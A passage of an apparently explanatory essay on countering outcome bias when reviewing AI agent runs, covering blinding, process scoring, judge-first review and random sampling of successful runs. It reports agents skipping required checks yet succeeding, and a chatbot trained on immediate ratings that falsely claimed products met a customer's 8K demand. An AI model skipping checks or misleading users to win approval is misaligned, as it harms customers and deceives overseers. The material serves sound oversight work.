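The last column is necessary because people can imagine harm from almost any run, including a careful one. Without it, the exercise might lower an approver's opinion of good and bad work alike. The column also sends approvers back to the trace, where they may find a skipped check they had overlooked.

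A form that asked for every conceivable danger could have the opposite effect, because approvers who struggled to fill ten lines might conclude that the run had been safe. Sanna's students apparently made a similar inference about the war. The same could happen with only two lines if the approver knows too little about the task to think of anything. Such approvers should be able to answer "I don't know", since the experiment with 12 alternatives suggests that people are less easily misled when they attribute the difficulty to their own ignorance.

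The exercise mainly addresses how likely approvers think harm was. An approver who judges the risk correctly but excuses it because no money was lost could fill in the form correctly and still approve the run. The trials of considering alternatives mostly measured hindsight bias, so they offer little evidence about this leniency. The form adapts those trials' methods to agent runs, and its effect on approvers is unknown.

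### Holding people accountable for the process

Another approach is to hold approvers accountable for how they reach each verdict rather than for results. Approvers accountable only for results have little reason to question a careless run that ended well, but having to explain their verdicts gives them more reason to open the trace and look for the required steps. A company could ask approvers to record which steps they confirmed, and managers could assess them on those records whether or not the runs later caused trouble.

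The closest trials come from auditing, where supervisors rate juniors lower when a justified investigation finds nothing. The investigation takes extra time, so the audit goes over budget, and the overrun is easier to see than the quality of the work. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism* sets out the obvious solution, which is for supervisors to reliably make up for the overrun with a good evaluation, so that juniors would have less to lose by investigating.

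In 2019, Brazel and colleagues tried to reduce outcome bias among audit supervisors by formally recording in the audit's budget file that juniors had gone over the budgeted hours because of skeptical work. Across three studies, supervisors still rated juniors lower when the check had found no misstatement, and the note did not reduce the effect. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism* adds that supervisors withheld credit even when the client's audit committee was likely to shield the team from the costs of the investigation, so those costs can't be the whole explanation.

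A similar note in an agent's report, explaining that a slow check delayed the run, may therefore do little to improve an approver's rating.

Rewarding people for fruitless checks can discourage the next check. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2021) gave 112 auditors a scenario in which they had recently investigated a warning sign and found nothing. Half read that their supervisor had given them a good evaluation for it, and half read that the evaluation was middling. All then reviewed a client whose sales figures looked healthy, although other measures, such as the number of customers, were falling.

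The auditors who had received the good evaluation recognized that a severe decline in the other measures didn't fit the sales figures, but they were less likely to act on this new warning sign and less willing to tell their manager about it. According to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, the reward had surprised them, and they thought they had been lucky and decided not to take another chance.

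In a second experiment, 36 auditors also followed up less after a reward, but 52 accounting graduate students followed up more. The reward didn't surprise the students, which suggests that the auditors had learned at work not to expect credit for such checks. In a third experiment, with 71 students, the half who read that their supervisor consistently supported justified investigations identified and investigated more warning signs than the others. Consistent support therefore looks more promising than an occasional reward, although this experiment did not test it on experienced auditors. In the first experiment, auditors whose own supervisors had often rewarded such work were more motivated to be skeptical, but a surprising reward still discouraged them.

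An approver who rejects a successful run is in a similar position to these auditors, because the rejection causes a delay and nobody can point to any harm it prevented. If a manager who usually complains about delays praises one such rejection, the approver may put the praise down to luck and approve the next careless run. A manager who backs every well-founded rejection gives approvers less reason to worry about the delay. But the 2021 experiments measured whether people followed up a warning sign before they knew what they would find. They don't show whether approvers with consistent support would judge a flaw more strictly when they already know that the run succeeded.

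## Debiasing by changing what the reviewer sees and when

A company can withhold the result from approvers until they have judged how the agent worked, since approvers who are told to disregard a result still remember it. Withholding the result takes more effort to set up than adding an instruction to the review form, but it requires less self-control from approvers.

### Hiding how a case ended

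Good practice in research on old patient records is to rate each record without knowing what happened to the patient. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for reviewing studies of a chest-pain score, explains why. Part of the score is a judgment of how suspicious the patient's history sounds. An assessor who knows that the patient later had a serious heart problem may call the same history "highly suspicious", which makes the score look better at predicting such problems than it is. The plan doesn't measure how much hiding the outcome helps.

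The experiments on doctors' verdicts come closer to measuring it. van Sassen and colleagues showed every supervisor an ending, but the Dutch emergency study by Plaum and colleagues included doctors who read none. It can therefore serve as a small trial of blinding, if we compare how well each group told good care (the abdominal pain case) from poor care (the chest pain case):

| What the doctors read | Called the good care adequate | Called the poor care adequate | Gap (points) |
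|---|---|---|---|
| Bad ending | 44% | 5% | 39 |
| No ending | 84% | 8% | 76 |
| Good ending | 88% | 24% | 64 |

Doctors who read no ending separated the two cases best, with a gap of 76 points compared with 64, but that difference could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. The benefit of hiding a bad ending is much clearer. Hiding the die in Brownback and Kuhn's game had a similar benefit, which is also uncertain.

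### Splitting a trial in two

Courts sometimes hide part of an outcome by splitting a trial. The jury first hears only the evidence on whether the defendant is liable, and it hears about the extent of the damage only if it finds the defendant liable. Otherwise, jurors tend to let evidence on one question affect their answer to the other. *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021) describes an experiment in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide liability, although it should affect only the compensation. In another experiment, mock jurors used the defendant's bad conduct to set the compensation.

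In The Jury Expert, the social psychologist Matt Groebe reports a test of splitting based on Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge case. Some students read about a planning hearing, and 41% of them would have required the city to hire a bridge operator. Others read about a trial after the flood. Of these, 54% found the city liable for not hiring an operator when the trial left out the extent of the damage, compared with 95% when it was included.

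On these figures, splitting the trial removed about three-quarters of the gap between the hearing and the full trial, far more than the judge's warning did in the original experiment. Groebe concludes that splitting eliminated hindsight bias, because the difference between 41% and 54% was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the article doesn't give the group sizes and a real difference of 13 points may remain.

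The three groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a flood had been. The damage therefore seems to have changed verdicts mostly by the direct route in Baron and Hershey's diagram, not by changing probability estimates. That is encouraging for approval work, because asking people to imagine other outcomes mainly addresses those estimates.

Jurors in a split trial still know that something went wrong, because someone sued. Groebe's second experiment suggests that they imagine the harm they aren't told about. Before giving a verdict in the split trial, some mock jurors read about a mild flood and described the most likely damage to the plaintiff's shop. Others read about a disastrous flood in Nashville and described the worst damage they could think of. In the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% in the second.

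An approver can guess the outcome in the same way. If only apparently successful runs reach the approver, deleting the final report hides very little. Blinding should work better if the queue mixes successes with failures and the approver knows it does.

### Judging before seeing the answer

When it is impractical to hide the result permanently, approvers can at least write down a judgment before they see it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this order with an AI's assessment in place of an outcome. They gave 150 people three criminal cases, each with witness statements that pointed mainly to guilt or mainly to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the statements.

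One group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The other group did the same two things in the opposite order. In the case where the AI was wrong, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Answer when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first made people's own judgments much more accurate, but most of the advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's wrong rating. The remaining difference in the bottom row could easily be chance. Still, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 gave the correct answer and 32 chose "medium".

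A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same result. On the three cases the AI rated wrongly, people who judged first were more accurate before they saw its ratings than people who saw the ratings from the start. After they saw the ratings, 31.3% of those who judged first answered all three cases correctly, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

Judging first may also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. In the first experiment, 35.1% of those who judged first were correct on both of the two cases where the AI was right, compared with 63.2% of the other group. That difference was not significant in the larger experiment.

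A successful refund is a fact, while an AI's rating is advice that people can reject, so the refund might influence an approver more or less than a rating would. But if approvers behave like these participants, they could soften a firm rejection to a "minor concern" after learning that the run succeeded. Recording the first judgment would then be useful only if it still carried some weight afterwards. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people judge first, the AI offers a second opinion and a third party settles any disagreement.

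### Blinding a language model

Unlike a person, a language model can ask a copy of itself that never learned the result, because a new session starts without that information. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on two older models, using yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each model's answer when it knew the applicant's race and gender with its answer when that information was missing.

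The table shows the average difference between the two answers in the log odds of a "yes", which would be zero for a blind decision.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The facts about race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| An instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A version without them, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

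The instructions reduced some of the average favoritism toward particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Only the answer from a separate, blinded copy brought the models closer to a blind decision than they were with no instruction.

The models were poor at preparing the blinded version themselves. Even when GPT-4.1 tried to remove an applicant's gender, it left words such as "he" or "she" in 18% to 33% of its requests, depending on the instruction. A company that wants to blind a model reviewer should therefore have ordinary software remove the outcome and check that none of it remains.

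Consulting a copy also leaves a log in which readers can see each time a model overruled the copy. In a separate test on disputes between a user and someone else, the models followed their blinded copy more often when it sided with the user (94% versus 89% for Qwen, 83% versus 76% for GPT-4.1).

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* examines the effect of blinding using 1,255 runs in which agents tried to write a test that would detect a known software bug. A visible check showed whether the test ran and failed on the faulty code, as it should. A hidden check then used the real fix to show whether the test had caught that bug rather than some other problem. Of the 722 tests that passed the visible check, only 208 passed the hidden one.

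A model with 32 billion parameters scored how well each agent had worked. Each comparison was between a run that passed the hidden check and one that failed it. The model gave the passing run the higher score in 72.8% of comparisons when it was not given the visible result, and in 83.1% when it was.

Much of the gain in the second figure may come from the visible result rather than from better judgment. Every run that passed the hidden check had also passed the visible one, so a judge could do better just by marking down visible failures. A company that combined such a score with the visible result would partly count that result twice. The blind score added information beyond the visible result. Among runs that passed the visible check, 42.0% of those with higher process scores also passed the hidden one, compared with 17.2% of those with lower scores.

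Four smaller judges added no clear information beyond the visible result and the cost of the run. The large judge did add information, but simple measures, such as how many files the agent had read and whether it had run its own test, captured most of it. A company might log those measures before paying for a model reviewer.

If the company also wants a model's opinion with the outcome included, it should ask in a fresh session. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined models that see an earlier evaluation before giving their own. It tested remedies on only one combination of model and task, where neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the anchoring effect.

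### Comparing a lucky case with an unlucky one

Another idea is to show the approver a careless run that ended well next to a careful one that ended badly, so that the contrast draws attention to the process. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) expected a similar comparison to reduce the bias. Their participants evaluated a person with fair intentions and a bad result, a person with selfish intentions and a good result, or both together.

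The bias persisted, and people gave outcomes more weight when they judged both cases together. The same thing happened when they rewarded or punished the two people, considered dealing with them again, and recommended how to divide money between investment managers. In the last of the five experiments, drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the outcomes reduced the bias in people who judged both cases.

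One of the four authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which Gino denies. Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work through a project called Many Co-Authors. In its entry for this paper, the other three authors all state that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the experiments. Zhang wrote in a 2023 note that Sezer and Zhang collected and analyzed all the data, and that only they had access to the files.

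That removes the concern about Gino's handling of the data, but it is the authors' own account. The entry lists the questions about raw data and reproducing the results as not applicable, so it does not show that anyone has independently checked the results. The paper deserves about as much weight as any set of experiments from one team that others have yet to repeat. It gives good reason not to assume that side-by-side review helps, but weaker support for the claim that it does harm.

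In the bypass experiments, by contrast, people who rated both endings showed less bias, but they were judging the same decision twice. In the experiments by Sezer and colleagues, the two cases differed in both intention and result. It is therefore more promising for an approver to compare the lucky run with an imagined run that has the same steps but a bad ending.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

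A single verdict forces an approver to weigh a skipped check against a correct refund. Two scores allow both facts to stand. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a reviewer of this kind for agents that operate web browsers. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a process score between 0 and 1:

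```
process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply
```

Skipped steps and invented facts lower the agent's score, but obstacles beyond its control, such as a sold-out product, do not. An early mistake lowers the score only once, so later steps that follow sensibly from it lose no further points.

The reviewing model writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. In earlier versions, it wrote the criteria and scored the run in one step, and it tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Human approvers might do the same if they decide which steps matter after seeing which ones the agent took.

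Process is harder to agree on than outcome. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

| Who judged | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 106 runs | 0.57 | 0.36 to 0.45 |
| The automated reviewer and people, same runs | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| The automated reviewer and people, another 140 runs | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Agreement between two people varied depending on whether they gave the process a yes-or-no verdict or a score, with 0.8 or more counted as a pass. Low agreement limits the use of process scores, because a change in an approver's score after the outcome appears might be ordinary inconsistency. Approvers would probably disagree less if they checked whether a specific step happened than if they judged whether the agent worked well, though these figures don't test that.

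This reviewer scores process and outcome separately, but neither score is blind, because the reviewer sees the whole run, including its end, when it scores the process. It seems to have been more useful for detecting good work with a bad result than for detecting luck. For GPT-5 on one set of web tasks, 63.5% of runs passed on process and only 39.9% on outcome.

Rosset and colleagues had people judge the 106 runs. For each run, participants gave their verdict before seeing the automated reviewer's, and could then change it. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One participant admitted giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". For example, an agent had found a list of maps but never passed it on to the user.

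Many of these changes were probably corrections, since the reviewer pointed to evidence that people could look up. But the experiment never showed anyone a deliberately wrong verdict, and Agudo and colleagues found that wrong ratings can undo correct judgments. The number of changed verdicts therefore measures only how much the reviewer influenced people, and someone has to read the reasons to find out whether that influence improved the verdicts.

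### A two-stage review of the refund

These methods can be combined for the refund agent. Before any run, the company writes down the required steps. When a run is ready for review, software removes the reply to the customer, the payment confirmation and the agent's final report. The approver then scores the remaining steps:

| Required step | Found in the trace? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Yes | 1 |
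| Look up the order | Yes | 1 |
| Read the policy for the item | Yes | 1 |
| Confirm that the order is eligible | No | 0 |
| Request payment of the authorized amount | Yes | 1 |

The agent earns four points out of five, or 0.80, so the run would pass at the mark Rosset and colleagues used, despite the missing check. An average lets four routine steps make up for one essential omission, so the company should mark some steps as mandatory and fail any run that skips one. The approver records "process: fail" and cannot edit that entry afterward.

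The software then reveals that the order was eligible and the refund correct. The approver records "outcome: good" and may propose a change to the process verdict, but only with a written reason. Wittlin's distinction between finding the facts and judging them helps to sort the reasons:

| Reason for changing the process verdict | Accept it? |
|---|---|
| "The order was eligible, so no harm was done." | No. The agent did not know that when it paid. |
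| "The payment system ran its own eligibility check, which the trace left out." | Yes. This is a new fact about how the work was done. |
| "The customer says the agent verified the wrong account." | Yes, if the records confirm it. The customer verification then fails too. |

A second person should decide whether to accept the change, because the approver now knows the outcome. If the second person also knows it, they have to rely on the written rule about acceptable reasons.

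The customer was owed the money, so the refund stands, but the company can still count the run as a process failure, require the eligibility check in the payment tool, or decline to give the agent more freedom. Separating these decisions from the refund may also make approvers more willing to record a failure, because doing so no longer delays the customer.

The log gives the company a rough measure of its own outcome bias. If approvers often ask to raise the process score after a success but rarely after a failure, the outcome is influencing them. The log will probably understate how lenient they would be in an ordinary review, because approvers who have committed to a score in writing may want to look consistent. To check, the company could give a random share of runs to approvers who see the outcome from the start and compare the two groups' verdicts. The trials described above tested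 parts of this procedure, mostly in other settings, and none tested all of it on agent runs.

Traces also reveal how runs ended, even with the reply removed. An approver who sees the purchase date and the length of the return period can work out that the order was eligible. Software could mask the date, but in other runs the reviewer may need the revealing fact to judge a step. For example, a coding agent's last test result shows what the agent checked, but it also strongly suggests whether the code works.

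Reviewers can partly avoid these biases by scoring the early steps before the run ends. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, scores based on only the first four of up to 14 actions helped predict the hidden result. Early scoring wouldn't catch a missing eligibility check at the end of a run. Reviewers can also answer narrow questions, such as "Was there an eligibility check before the payment?", whose answers should depend less on how the approver feels about the result. Partial blinding may still be worthwhile, since the split trial reduced liability verdicts even though jurors knew there had been a flood.

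### The cost of checking successes

A two-stage review can't help with runs that nobody reviews, and many organizations look closely only after something has gone wrong. For instance, according to St Emlyn's, the UK was introducing medical examiners in 2019 to review all deaths, but reviewing deaths leaves out the mistakes that patients survived.

To find corrupt successes, a company has to examine some successful runs at random. If 5% of them contain a violation, the chance that a sample of n runs includes at least one is:

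```
chance = 1 - 0.95^n

n = 58:  94.9%
n = 59:  95.2%
```

So 59 runs are enough for a 95% chance. On average, a sample of that size would contain about three violations. But including a violation is not the same as noticing it. The last column of this table assumes that reviewers notice 39%, which is the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*:

| Successes with a violation | Runs for a 95% chance of including one | Runs for a 95% chance of noticing one |
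|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 37 |
| 5% | 59 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 767 |

In the study of run summaries by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took up to 8.7 minutes on average to judge a short web task. At that speed, 59 runs would take about eight and a half hours and 153 runs about 22 hours. Overnight runs would take far longer to check, so a company might sample whole runs for tasks that are quick to check and only the riskiest steps for tasks that are slow to check.

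If reviewers find no violations in 59 runs, and would have noticed any that occurred, the true rate is probably below 5% but may not be zero. At a desk that pays 10,000 refunds a month, a 4% rate would mean 400 violations a month. The sample must also be random. If reviewers choose runs that look odd, they may find more violations, but they can't use the count to estimate how common violations are.

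### When reviewers should see the consequences

Even when the approver can't see the outcome, somebody has to check that the work is correct, because a careful process can end in a wrong answer. This happened to the people who accepted an agent's answer because its steps seemed reasonable. In the two-stage review, the approver checks correctness after scoring the steps. A different person or an automated test could check it instead, which would keep the outcome hidden from the approver for longer.

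There is also evidence that evaluators sometimes judge better when they see more of what happened afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise people on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see each product's features but the customer could not. Training used ratings of the advice, mostly from a larger language model that played the customer.

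Liang and colleagues first trained a chatbot on ratings given right after it advised a customer on a purchase. Satisfaction rose, but the real benefit to customers fell below zero, which means they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot said that two products met the customer's demand for 8K resolution when no product did. The researchers then let the evaluator see a simulated result of the purchase before rating the advice. Training on those ratings improved both satisfaction and real benefit, and a study with human users also favored the chatbot trained this way.

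This doesn't contradict the case for blinding, because the evaluators lacked facts that the chatbot had, and a disappointing purchase revealed that the advice was false. They were like an approver who has seen only an agent's summary and hasn't read the trace.

Liang and colleagues also used simulated consequences instead of waiting for real ones. They argue mathematically that the evaluator's own forecast is unsafe because the chatbot's words can influence it, whereas a simulation can be kept separate from them. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about them.

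A company could use the same idea to show approvers the risks of a process. It could replay the refund agent's steps on ten orders, nine eligible for a refund and one not, to match the usual proportions. The approver would see nine correct refunds and one $80 payment that the company didn't owe, whereas the real run showed only a satisfied customer. The replay shows the risk accurately only if the company's figure for the share of ineligible orders is accurate, and its effect on approvers is untested.
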